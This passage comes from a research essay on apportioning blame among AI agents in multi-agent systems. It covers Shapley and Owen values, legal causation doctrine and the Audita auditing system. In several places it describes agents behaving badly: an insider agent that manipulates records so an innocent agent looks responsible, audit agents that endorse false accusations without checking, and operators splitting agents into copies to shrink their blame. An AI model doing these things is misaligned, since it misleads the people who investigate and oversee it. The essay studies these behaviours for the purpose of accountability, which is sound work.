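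Of that 0.82, 0.374 (45.6%) came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54.4%) from the change in the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this split to assign blame. A clinician might reasonably foresee the effect on the patient but not the reactions of an unfamiliar AI. Leaving out those reactions would reduce the clinician's blame to 73.5% of the full amount. A's developer could make a similar argument if it could not have known that another firm's agent would copy A.

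The researchers then examined 8,728 alternative actions, each with a total effect of at least 0.8, from 600 failed treatments. They measured the effect through the AI's responses and through the clinician's responses separately. The sum of the two effects could differ from the effect of both responding together by as much as 95%, so they used the Shapley value to divide the joint effect. As they made the clinician more trusting of the AI, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI.

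A second experiment illustrates why an investigator who holds later agents fixed will always clear an agent that only gives orders, even if those orders change the outcome. A language model acted as planner and told two other agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. In one test, the researchers made one of these agents pick up a green object, although the planner had told it to pick up a pink one. In another, they changed the planner's instruction to green. Both changes had the same total effect on the team's reward. But the planner can't move objects itself, so its instruction affected the reward only through the other agent's response. If the researchers had held that agent fixed, they would have found that the instruction had no effect.

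The percentages depend on the order of calculation. Suppose B copies A, C still approves, and the environment is the record of confirmations. If only B responds to A's refusal, A's original confirmation is still on record and the company loses its money, so the formula assigns the whole $90,000 effect to the environment. If the record changes first, B's confirmation remains and the company loses its money unless B also responds, so the formula assigns the whole effect to B.

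### Two rules for the decisive step

The assumption about later agents also underlies a disagreement over which step to call decisive. The usual rule picks the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues instead pick the step where failure became inevitable. If an agent invents a fact and a later verifier is supposed to catch such errors, the run is still recoverable until the verifier misses the error, so they blame the verifier.

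*SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for auditing search agents, uses nearly the opposite rule. Its instructions define the decisive step as the one that set the wrong path, "not the last chance to fix it". According to the instructions, almost every failed run could in principle have recovered later. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' formal definition, under which failure is inevitable once every "feasible" continuation fails. Failure becomes inevitable only near the end of most runs if any lucky recovery counts as feasible, but it can become inevitable much earlier if only the later agents' usual behavior counts.

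Some methods mix the two ideas. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* defines the root cause as the earliest decisive error but excludes any error that a later agent corrected. When fixing any one of several steps would have saved the run, Liao and colleagues prefer the step that introduced the error to later steps that passed it on.

If B copies A, these rules can blame any of the three agents.

| Rule | Agent blamed |
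|---|---|
| Earliest correction that prevents the loss, with later agents responding | A |
| Earliest correction that prevents the loss, with later agents held fixed | C |
| Corrected steps up to a point, then the original later steps | B |
| Latest step where redrawing still helps | C, if C usually catches such frauds |
| Last missed chance by an agent with a duty to check | C |
| Step that introduced the error | A |

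The disagreement could affect many existing labels. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs in Who&When, a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labelled the culprit. The last-chance rule might shift the blame to some of these agents, depending on whether they had a duty to check that step. A method can therefore score badly on a benchmark because it follows a different rule from the one behind the labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly records where an error began separately from the step whose correction would have saved the run.

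Engineers have practical reasons to prefer either rule. Correcting A prevents this kind of error, while improving C would also catch errors from other agents. A label that can blame only one agent identifies only one of the two possible repairs.

### Intervening causes in law

Courts have long dealt with harm that results partly from someone else's later conduct. An intervening cause is an act or event that comes after the defendant's breach and helps produce the harm. If it is serious enough to end the defendant's liability, American lawyers call it a superseding cause, and English lawyers say it breaks the chain of causation.

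A later person's foreseeable carelessness doesn't usually end the first person's liability. Under section 452 of the second *Restatement of Torts*, another person's failure to prevent the harm is not normally a superseding cause unless the duty to prevent it has shifted entirely to that person. By analogy, C's failure wouldn't normally clear A's developer of liability, because C existed to catch mistakes like A's. It might if the contracts made C's supplier solely responsible for stopping fraud.

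In the English case *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a careless driver overturned his car in a tunnel. The police inspector in charge forgot to close the tunnel, then sent two officers back through it against the traffic, and an oncoming car hit one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector's negligence had broken the chain of causation, so the first driver was not liable for the officer's injuries. Similarly, A's developer would have a better defense if C had rejected the payment and an employee had then recklessly overridden the rejection.

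An older legal rule resembled Chen and colleagues'. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), the claimant had left his donkey on a road with its front feet tied, and a speeding wagon killed it. He recovered his loss despite his carelessness, because the driver could have avoided the collision. American courts developed this into the doctrine of "last clear chance", but most gave it up once they could divide a loss according to each side's fault. That history weakens the case for blaming only the last agent that could have helped, at least for deciding who pays.

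Courts also have to decide what a person would have done next. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor negligently failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble. She said she wouldn't have put a tube in his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords approved asking both what she would in fact have done and whether leaving out the tube would itself have been negligent. The claim failed because the court accepted expert evidence that a competent doctor might have made the same choice.

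The second question prevents defendants from escaping liability by pointing to a further breach of their own. Suppose the firm that runs C carelessly lets a payment skip C's review. It couldn't defend itself by proving that C would have wrongly approved the payment anyway. So the court considers how later conduct would have responded to the change, but assumes the defendant's own later conduct would have met the standard of care.

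### Faithful relays

A relay is an agent that passes on what it received. If B copies an error from A, B's confirmation is wrong, but B didn't introduce the error. *BLADE* (2026) examines each handover between agents and distinguishes faithful use of a source, passing on an existing error, and breaches such as misreading the source or adopting it without a required check.

B could fall into either of the last two groups, depending on its task. If it was told to put A's answer into a standard format, it passed on an existing error. If it was told to look up the account itself, it adopted A's answer without the required check. B's confirmation is the same in both cases, so an investigator needs its instructions as well as its output. Du and Chen's Audita system likewise marks faithful relays as "conduits" to distinguish them in its report from the agent that started the error.

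An agent that should be checking reports can also pass them on without checking them. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied language models that were supposed to hold other agents accountable. The models almost never made their own accusations, but they endorsed a large share of the false ones that reached them. Removing one clause from their reporting form made them rely less on earlier reports, but whether that helped overall depended on how reliable those reports were.

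This affects any baseline in which C can respond. If C mostly repeats the conclusion from the lookups, correcting A might also change C's decision, and the effect attributed to A would include C's failure to check anything.

Letting later agents respond can also make an innocent agent look decisive. Du and Chen describe an insider who sends a harmful command only if another agent's message is present, and otherwise behaves properly. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the innocent sender is a but-for cause. Their system tests for this by replacing the insider's conduct with what its duties require. If the message no longer matters, the insider created the message's apparent importance. This can also happen without malice. In the variant, A's importance comes from B's habit of copying, and much of it would disappear if B did its own lookup.

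### Preemption

Letting everyone respond gives a misleading answer in cases of preemption. In the example of the two database deletions, a rerun without the noon order still ends with the database gone at 12:05, which suggests that the noon order made no difference.

The investigator has to hold fixed the fact that the second agent's order deleted nothing, as Halpern's definition allows. Holding only the order fixed doesn't help, because in the rerun the database would still exist and the order would delete it. Backup agents and automatic retries can cause the same problem, since removing the first action from the rerun may trigger the second.

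Du and Chen deal with preemption before comparing any alternatives. In their system, the sender of each message states the change it intends to make. The system then checks whether that change happened and contributed to the harm. The 12:05 order fails this check and gets zero responsibility. The noon order passes, so the system goes on to assess its effect.

Du and Chen's benchmark, CulpaBench, includes a pair of accidents with identical messages. In one, two commands took effect, and either alone was enough to cause the harm. In the other, a safety lock stopped the second command before it reached the machine. A method that reads only the messages must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. Their system, Audita, distinguished the two accidents every time, although they built the benchmark around the same theory of causation as the system. The pair still shows that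 investigators need records of what happened in the world as well as what the agents wrote.

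## Redundant agents and overdetermined harm

In preemption, only one of the duplicate causes takes effect. When all of them take effect, as with A's and B's confirmations, each additional agent that fails can change the blame assigned to the others, even though their conduct stays the same. This matters for AI agents because a company can run many copies of one agent at little cost.

### More lookup agents

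Suppose the company runs k lookup agents instead of two. (Here k is not the number of changes in Chockler and Halpern's formula.) C still needs only one confirmation to approve a payment. All k agents wrongly confirm the fraudster's account, and C approves the payment. The baseline is flawless conduct.

With one lookup agent, that agent and C are both but-for causes. When k is 2 or more, no lookup agent is a but-for cause, because correcting one leaves the other confirmations in place. Likewise, neither of the two merged fires was a but-for cause. C remains a but-for cause for any k.

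A lookup agent becomes decisive only if the other k − 1 refuse, so its degree of responsibility is 1/((k − 1) + 1) = 1/k. C's degree is always 1.

For the Shapley value, imagine the k + 1 agents switching to their actual conduct in a random order. If C switches first, the loss occurs when the next agent switches, and that agent is a lookup. If C switches later, at least one confirmation is already in place, so C's own switch brings about the loss. C comes first in 1/(k + 1) of the orders, which gives

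C's share = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

each lookup agent's share = 1/(k(k + 1)).

| Lookup agents (k) | But-for causes | Degree of each lookup | Shapley value of each lookup | All lookups together | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lookup and C | 1 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 2 | C only | 1/2 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 3 | C only | 1/3 | $7,500 | $22,500 | $67,500 |
| 10 | C only | 1/10 | $818 | $8,182 | $81,818 |

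The lookups' degrees of responsibility always add up to 1. If an investigator scaled the degrees so that they added up to the loss, C would bear $45,000 for any k. Under the Shapley value, C's share nearly doubles between the first row and the last, although C makes the same mistake in each. C's mistake may be more excusable in the last row, because ten confirmations would reassure a careful checker more than one, at least if the ten agents seemed to work independently.

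### A test with cloned agents

Credit for good work raises the same problem. If either of two identical agents could have done the whole job, the Shapley value gives each half of the credit by symmetry, while leave-one-out gives them none. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* is therefore wrong to claim that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit under the Shapley value.

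In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu measured how duplication affects leave-one-out. Three agents answered separate parts of 50 medical questions, and a language model scored the combined answers. They scored every possible group of agents to get exact Shapley values, then checked how closely methods that need less computation matched them. Leave-one-out's ranking had a correlation of 0.575 with the Shapley ranking, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Its average error was 15.08 points.

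They then gave every agent an identical clone and added each clone's score to the original's. Agreement between leave-one-out and the Shapley values fell to 0, and the error rose to 21.18 points. With four agents instead of three, agreement fell from 0.443 to 0. The drop was inevitable because removing any one agent leaves a clone that does the same work. In the researchers' simplest example, three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each gets 14/3 points under the Shapley value and 0 under leave-one-out. Lu and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in their WorkBench teams, where two workers had the same role.

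Jiang, Zhu and Zhu's own method uses a language model to trace ideas through the record of a single run, without reruns. They list its agreement as 0.814 and its error as 6.61 points both with and without clones. Because the figures are identical, they look like the original results carried over, so they are weak evidence that the method handles clones.

The method may not always recognize duplicate contributions. In one of its errors, two agents had each linked a patient's ulcers to leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection. The scoring criterion required an answer saying that the ulcers "may indicate" the disease. The language model rejected the second agent's wording as too definite, so the first agent got all the credit. Someone who reads a log to assign blame could also overlook a duplicate because it was worded differently.

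### More checkers

Now suppose that one lookup agent wrongly confirms the account and m checkers each approve the payment, when a rejection by any of them would have stopped it. The loss requires all m + 1 mistakes, so it occurs when the last agent switches to its actual conduct. Every agent is equally likely to be last, so

each agent's share = 1/(m + 1).

With one checker, the lookup agent and the checker bear $45,000 each. With two checkers, each of the three agents bears $30,000, and with nine checkers, each of the ten bears $9,000. But correcting any one agent would have prevented the whole $90,000 loss, so each is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, however many others failed.

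With k lookups and m checkers, a lookup brings about the loss only if all the checkers switch before any lookup does. The lookups' combined share is therefore k! × m!/(k + m)!. With two of each, that share is 1/6, or $15,000, and the checkers bear the other $75,000.

When an investigator divides a fixed bill, the shares have to fall as more agents fail, or the company would profit from the fraud. But smaller shares weaken each supplier's incentive to be careful. A supplier that expects to pay $9,000 has little reason to spend $20,000 on a better checker, even if that checker would have saved $90,000.

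A share that falls as more agents fail is hard to defend as a judgment on one agent's conduct. A checker that approves the payment makes the same mistake, with the same power to prevent the loss, whether or not eight others make it too. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines the legal scholar Andrew Simester's view that one agent's failure to prevent a harm cannot relieve another agent of causal responsibility for it. On that view, the lookup's confirmation is no less a cause because nine reviews also failed. But the view concerns causal responsibility, not how much each supplier should pay. An investigator could therefore report each agent's share of the bill alongside what correcting that agent would have saved.

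### Precautions that needed each other

Any one of the m checkers could have prevented the loss alone, but some precautions work only together. Suppose a monitoring agent should raise an alert about suspicious accounts, and a second agent should freeze any payment to an account named in an alert. The monitoring agent raises no alert, and the second agent has a fault that would have made it ignore one. Each supplier can truthfully say that the money would have been lost even if its own agent had worked, so neither omission is a but-for cause. Each has degree 1/2, and if these are the only two agents under investigation, each bears half of the loss under the Shapley value.

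Lawyers discuss this problem using a car with faulty brakes. A rental company fails to repair the brakes, the driver never tries to use them, and the car hits a pedestrian. Enno Fischer's *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers* models the case with a rule that the brakes operate only if the company has repaired them and the driver applies them. Swapping the company and the driver leaves this model unchanged, so any definition that counts one failure as a cause must also count the other. Under Halpern's modified definition, each failure is part of a cause.

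Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, instead gives one failure priority over the other. According to Fischer, Wright first held that the driver's failure preempted the company's. Since 2022, Wright has given priority to the company's failure. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, Wright (2025) explains that "you cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process", so if the brakes were already useless, the driver's failure to apply them was not a cause of the accident. Fischer, who mainly discusses Wright's earlier view, argues that the case is difficult to model as preemption.

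Wright's current rule would have an awkward result for the two payment agents. If the freezing agent broke on Monday and the monitoring agent missed the fraud on Tuesday, only the freezing agent's failure would count as a cause. The monitoring agent's supplier would escape blame because somebody else's safeguard had failed first, even though an engineer would have to repair both agents to stop the next fraud.

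The example comes from the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), which supports any of these views less strongly than its fame suggests. Bertie Green rented a car and hit a woman named Adams, who sued the rental company over its brakes. The court held that rental companies must take reasonable care to inspect their cars, because bad brakes endanger other people on the road. But the evidence about these brakes conflicted, and some of it suggested that Green had driven fast across a crowded crossing without trying to brake. The court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had refused to give the jury two instructions that fitted this evidence.

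Wright admits that he and others have misdescribed the case. In the usual account, the brakes were defective, but the court cleared the company because the accident would have happened anyway. Wright reads the court as holding that there was not enough evidence to prove a defect.

Wright contrasts the brakes with a 2025 Florida verdict that held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver had bent down to pick up his phone and missed a stop sign. He could override the car's automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Wright counts both the driver's inattention and Tesla's failure to make the car stop as but-for causes, assuming that an attentive driver would have had time to brake. Either precaution would then have prevented the crash, as with the m checkers.

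The legal scholar David Fischer (1992) argues in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* that courts must consider policy as well as facts to deal satisfactorily with harms that have several sufficient causes. The payment agents example gives his view some support, since the suppliers could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about who should pay.

### Treating copies as one group

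Treating extra copies as a group is one way to stop them from changing everyone's share. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, works like the Shapley value but uses only the orders in which each group's members switch consecutively. If all k lookups form one group, C switches before the whole group in half of the orders and after it in the other half. The group and C therefore each bear $45,000 for any k. With ten lookups, each lookup bears $4,500 instead of $818 under the Shapley value.

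Grouping the m checkers has a similar effect. The lookup then bears $45,000 however many checkers fail, and the checkers divide the other $45,000.

The difficulty is choosing the groups. In the original payment case, suppose A and B have the same prompt but run on different language models, while A and C run on the same model but have different prompts.

| Grouping | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
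| No groups | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| A with B (same prompt) | $22,500 | $22,500 | $45,000 |
| A with C (same model) | $22,500 | 0 | $67,500 |

B can cause the loss only if it switches after C and before A. Grouping A with C rules out that order, so B receives no blame, although it made the same mistake as A. The Owen value also requires each agent to belong to only one group, so it cannot reflect A's connections to both B and C.

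Lu and colleagues compared the Owen value with the Shapley value and the Myerson value, which takes into account which agents communicate. The three methods usually ranked agents similarly, with average pairwise correlations of 0.76 to 1. Similar rankings may be enough for an engineer choosing which agent to improve, but not for the suppliers, because grouping A with B cuts C's bill by $15,000 even though C stays at the top of the ranking.

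### Splitting an agent on purpose

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant poses as several. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied how this affects payments to people who supply data. Suppose participant i, one of n, turns itself into two identical copies, and the second copy adds nothing once the first is present. The copies' combined Shapley value then differs from i's original value by

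Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)!] × (n − 2|S| − 1) × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The factor n − 2|S| − 1 is positive for small groups and negative for large ones. Copying therefore raises the total for a participant that matters mostly in small groups and lowers it for one that matters mostly in large groups. Han and colleagues prove that the total never falls if participants always add less as a group grows, which is often true of data.

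When a system has a checker, C, a lookup agent's confirmation does damage only if C also approves. If A is the only lookup agent, n is 2, A adds harm only when it joins C, and its supplier pays $45,000. If the supplier runs two copies of A, n is 3 and each copy adds harm only when it joins C without the other copy. The formula then gives each copy 1/6 × (−1) × $90,000 = −$15,000, so the supplier pays $30,000 in total.

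The effect of splitting depends on the rest of the system.

| System before the split | Agent that becomes two | Supplier's bill before | Supplier's bill after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup, one checker | The lookup | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Two lookups, one checker | One lookup | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Three lookups, one checker | One lookup | $7,500 | $9,000 |
| Two lookups, no checker | One lookup | $45,000 | $60,000 |
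| One lookup, one checker | The checker, if either half could have stopped the payment | $45,000 | $60,000 |

So an operator can sometimes lower its share by splitting an agent. The supplier of a single lookup could run ten copies and pay $8,182 instead of $45,000, with C's supplier paying the difference. C's supplier has the opposite incentive. In the last row of the table, it saves $15,000 if the investigator counts the two halves of its checker as one agent.

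Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that this conflict is unavoidable for credit. In their example, two data suppliers are both necessary for a result, so each gets half the credit. If one splits its data between two accounts, and all three accounts are now necessary, its share rises to two-thirds. No method can give every account exactly its Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by splitting. The single lookup shows that the same is true of blame.

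Methods that discourage agents from splitting into copies when dividing credit can encourage it when dividing blame. Under the Banzhaf index, k copies of a lookup together bear k/2ᵏ of the loss, which is 1/2 for one or two copies, 3/8 for three and about 1% for ten. Burnat and Davidson derive the same totals for their data supplier, who would lose credit by splitting into three or more accounts but would reduce its share of any blame the same way. Leave-one-out is worse, since one extra copy reduces the lookup's blame to zero. A method for dividing blame needs to keep an agent's total blame the same when the agent splits.

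Burnat and Davidson's solution is to collect evidence about which accounts hold copies of the same material, merge those accounts, and calculate values for the merged groups. They tested it on simulated data suppliers that submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under extra names. With the ordinary Shapley value, a cheating supplier received 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly, compared with 0.96 times with merging.

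The solution needs good evidence, and similar content is not always enough. If a supplier divides its data so that no two accounts hold similar items, detecting the split requires other evidence, such as links between accounts or identity checks. A strict similarity test leaves some copies unmerged, while a loose one merges honest suppliers whose data happen to be alike. Burnat and Davidson note that splitting stops being profitable once extra identities cost more than they bring in, but another copy of a lookup agent may cost its supplier very little.

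### What counts as one agent

Matching outputs do not prove that two agents are copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while reports that look different can be reworked versions of the same observation. If A and B both write "account verified", they may have checked two separate bank databases, or B may have repeated A's answer. To tell which happened, an investigator needs to know where each agent got its information.

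A shared prompt, model or operator can be a reason to group agents, but each grouping serves a different purpose. A useful test is which agents a single correction would have changed. If A and B share a prompt that omits a step, the omission can be a but-for cause of the loss, because adding the step could have corrected both agents. If they share only a model, a better prompt for A might have left B's mistake in place.

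Agents that share a model also do not necessarily make the same mistakes. An investigator can test whether they do by running both agents on many similar invoices. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of the fraudulent accounts. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm about 1% of those accounts. If both wrongly confirm the same 10%, they are effectively one lookup.

If one company operates both agents, that matters mainly for deciding who pays for the harm. Grouping the agents by operator is reasonable for that purpose, but it may mislead someone deciding what to fix. Although the company could have corrected both agents, its engineers might have needed two different repairs if it built them separately.

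### Testing changes to groups

Another approach is to correct several agents at once and see whether the harm disappears. Correcting A and B together would have saved the $90,000, but testing either agent alone can't show this. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a metric of how much one agent restricts another's possible moves. The formula is the same as for one agent, except that every agent in the group switches to its prescribed move at the same time.

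In the paper's main example, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian each block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. Replacing only the robot's move or only the first pedestrian's move with the prescribed one leaves both moves blocked, so each scores zero alone. Replacing both frees the two moves, so the pair gets a positive score.

George and colleagues want to avoid both a responsibility gap, in which a group is responsible but none of its members is, and the opposite problem, in which an investigator blames everyone nearby. Their algorithm first sets aside the agents that left the affected agent with more options than the norm would have. It then tests single agents, pairs and larger groups, and puts those that restrict the affected agent into a top tier. Next, it assumes that everyone in the top tier made the prescribed move, and looks for other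 agents who would give the affected agent further options if they had made it too. It puts these agents into a lower tier because their influence depended on what the top tier did.

The researchers tried this with eight agents on the same kind of grid used for the individual metric, and the prescribed move was always to stay put. In the robot example, the robot counted as restricting three of the seven pedestrians under the individual metric and all seven under the group metric. For one pedestrian, the number of agents counted as restricting them rose from one to four.

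The group metric was also tested in three kinds of simulation at a road junction, with 250 cases of each. Agents started in random places and crossed aggressively in the first kind, crossed gently from left to right in the second, and moved at random in the third. The metric found the most additional agents in the aggressive crossings and the fewest in the random movement. It also tended to find more when other agents were close to the affected agent.

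The tiers closely matched rankings based on the Shapley value. In the robot example, their agreement was at least 0.93 for every affected agent, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking. Agreement between the individual metric and the tiers was as low as 0.42, and for two pedestrians the individual metric assigned no responsibility to anyone. However, the simulated agents did not react to one another, and a prescribed move other than staying put could have changed all these scores.

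The same search would work in the payment case. C would be in the top tier because correcting it prevents the loss, and so would A and B as a pair. The agent that emailed the lunch menu would be in no tier. The tiers do not determine how much each supplier should pay. George and colleagues suggest using the Shapley value to set penalties once the search has found the agents involved.

Testing every group of agents can take too many reruns. If ten lookup agents all erred and only correcting all ten together prevents the loss, a search that starts with single agents and moves to larger groups has to test 1,023 groups to find the one that matters. An investigator who already suspects that the ten are copies with the same mistake can correct them all in a single rerun.

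## Separating breach of duty from causal involvement

Correcting agents in groups identifies every agent whose conduct mattered to the loss, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose B confirmed the account because the fraudster had altered the supplier file that B was told to consult. Correcting A and B together would still have saved the $90,000, so B is placed in the top tier with A. Several researchers have therefore proposed blaming an agent only if it broke a duty assigned to it and that breach made a difference.

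### Rule-breakers and causes

Engineers needed this distinction before language-model agents existed, because component suppliers also argue about who pays. *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* (2010) requires evidence of both a fault and a causal link between the fault and the damage to establish liability. *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* (2015) bases its test for that link on what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. This is the duty-compliant baseline, except that a technical specification defines correct behavior instead of the law's reasonable person standard.

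*Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) uses the film *Flight* to illustrate the difference between breaching a duty and causing harm. A drunk pilot's plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff failed to replace a part. The pilot and the staff all broke the rules, but only the staff's breach caused the dive. The pilot might lose his licence, while the staff could go to prison if passengers died.

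*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015), a second paper by the same researchers, analyzes a computer break-in. A user's program receives an encryption key that supposedly belongs to a server, asks three notary programs whether the key is genuine, and follows the majority. The key is an attacker's, but all three notaries vouch for it, so the user's program sends the attacker its password. Two notaries would have been enough for a majority, so the analysis finds three separate causes, each with a different pair of notaries. Every cause also includes the user's program, even though it did what it was supposed to do.

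The server is also part of every cause, because it let the attacker in. It had broken the rules by exchanging messages with an unrelated user, but its own program prescribed everything it contributed to the break-in. Datta and colleagues call such a participant a "harmless deviant" and remove it from the list of those to blame.

They also test the duties. If the harm could have happened even with every program following its rules, those rules are not a reasonable standard for assigning blame. George and colleagues' requirement that prescribed moves never lead to a collision serves the same purpose.

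### How Audita reaches a verdict

A security protocol prescribes a program for each participant, but an agent built on a language model has no such program to compare its actions against. Audita, an auditing system by Du and Chen, uses a register of written duties instead. They designed it for robot fleets commanded by language models, but an investigator can apply it to any harm that can be stated as a condition on the record, such as "the payment went to an account that isn't the supplier's".

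The first step, before any harm occurs, is to record the agents' messages. Each message includes its author's name, its content, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, the change the author intends, and a digital signature. At regular intervals, the system publishes a short code calculated from all the recent messages. If someone later alters or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the code. An investigator can then sort messages into verified, suspect and missing, and base the findings only on the verified ones.

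After a harm, the investigator traces the listed responses backwards from the outcome. The investigator then applies Du and Chen's production gate, which clears agents whose commands never took effect, such as the agent that issued the 12:05 deletion command.

Next comes the graded causal test. Audita applies Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause to the remaining messages and gives each cause the grade

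1 / (number of facts in the cause + number of facts held fixed).

An agent's grade is the highest grade among the causes it takes part in. A's and B's confirmations together form one cause with nothing held fixed, so each agent gets 1/2, the same as its degree of responsibility. Splitting one message into several doesn't change an agent's grade. If the register required a message that an agent never sent, the model treats the message's absence as a possible cause.

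Audita then reruns the events with the supposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin. This makes it more likely to miss a real cause than to report a false one. If a run can't be reproduced exactly, Audita repeats the reruns and gives a confidence interval.

The verdict lists duty, breach, causation and harm separately for each agent. An agent is culpable only if it broke a registered duty and has a grade above zero. In one version of the payment case, the lookups must report what their supplier files show, and C must reject any account that differs from its own copy of the file.

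| Agent | What it did | Breach | Grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confirmed the account although its file showed another one | Yes | 1/2 | Culpable |
| B | Correctly reported a file that the fraudster had altered | No | 1/2 | Involved, not culpable |
| C | Approved the payment although its file showed another account | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Reporting agent | Skipped a required summary that nothing reads | Yes | 0 | In breach, without effect |

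Listing only causes would not distinguish A from B, and listing only breaches would not distinguish C from the reporting agent. Separating breach from causal involvement also protects agents from manipulation. An insider can make a fully compliant agent's action decide the outcome, so causal involvement alone is weak ground for blame.

When evidence is missing, Audita reports a range instead of a single grade. If someone deleted B's message from the record, A's grade would be 1/2 if B had confirmed the account and 1 if B had refused, so the range would be 1/2 to 1. In 450 tests with deleted messages, the range always contained the true value. Forged messages had no effect on the signed record, but on an unsigned copy the same forgeries made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 tests.

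### Tests on arithmetic teams

Du and Chen first tried Audita on teams of language models solving GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. A planner directed three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers by a stated rule, and a verifier checked the result. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. Du and Chen injected faults, guided by the MAST study of how multi-agent systems fail. Three batches of 480 cases produced 145 failures.

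They measured the distance between the responsibility that each method assigned and the correct assignment, so a perfect method would score 0.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without the duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

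By the researchers' standard, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 138 of the 145 failures, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure by doing its duty. The judge had to name one agent, so it couldn't be fully right about these cases. It also ran on the same 2024 model as the agents, and a current model might judge better.

Without the duties, Audita scored no better than the method of changing one step at a time. The whole improvement from 0.408 therefore came from checking which agent had broken a rule, and the more elaborate causal test added nothing on these problems.

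Audita's lead over the Shapley value is less secure than its lead over the judge. The better version of Audita is ahead by only 0.064, and each method's error had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 across the three batches. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value had the lower error, 0.041 against Audita's 0.111. Audita was ahead by 0.037 with Llama-3.1-8B, but that test had only 25 usable failures.

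### Accidents in a simulated factory

CulpaBench, the second test, consists of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a factory with several robots. In the safety incidents, harm occurs when a robot comes within half a metre of a person. The researchers modelled the incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents. They compared the methods on 300 incidents for each of five causal structures.

| Structure | Audita | Audita without the duties | Judge | One step at a time | Shapley value |
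|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, each sufficient | 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| The same, but a lock blocked one command | 0 | 0.667 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Preempted command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Required halt never sent | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Error passed along a chain | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.367 | 0.303 | 0.433 | 0.452 |

Here too, the duties do much of the work, since Audita does worse than the judge on average without them.

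In another 300 incidents, an outside event caused the harm and no agent was at fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them. The language-model judges blamed an agent every time, in all three prompt formats, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. This result depends less than any other on the researchers' theory of responsibility, because any sensible theory would clear agents that had no part in the accident. A company that asks a language model which agent was at fault should first check whether the model ever answers "none".

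Du and Chen also tested the system on a common kind of fatal accident that they had held back until they finished building it. In these accidents, a robot starts moving while a worker is repairing it because one agent failed to send a required halt. The other agents' commands were all within the rules. In 74 such incidents, Audita blamed only the agent that failed to send the halt. The method that changes one step at a time always blamed the innocent agent that had acted. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the researchers included the agent that failed to send the halt in the list of suspects.

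### How far the scores reflect definitions

The correct answers in CulpaBench come from rerunning the simulated factory and applying Chockler and Halpern's degree, limited to agents that broke a registered duty. Audita uses the same degree and duties, but Du and Chen wrote the answer key as a separate program that shares no code with Audita's causal engine. Comparing the two programs exposed a mistake in the production gate, which had discarded every halt command, even when a badly timed halt caused the accident. Such a check can find programming mistakes but not a flaw in a definition that both programs share. Audita's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it calculates what its designers intended, but much weaker evidence that people should assign blame this way.

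Another problem with the Shapley comparison is that Shapley shares have to add up to a fixed total, unlike degrees of responsibility. In the original payment case, C's Shapley share is 2/3 of the loss, while its degree of responsibility is 1, or 1/2 after scaling, so a correct Shapley calculation would count as an error on either scale.

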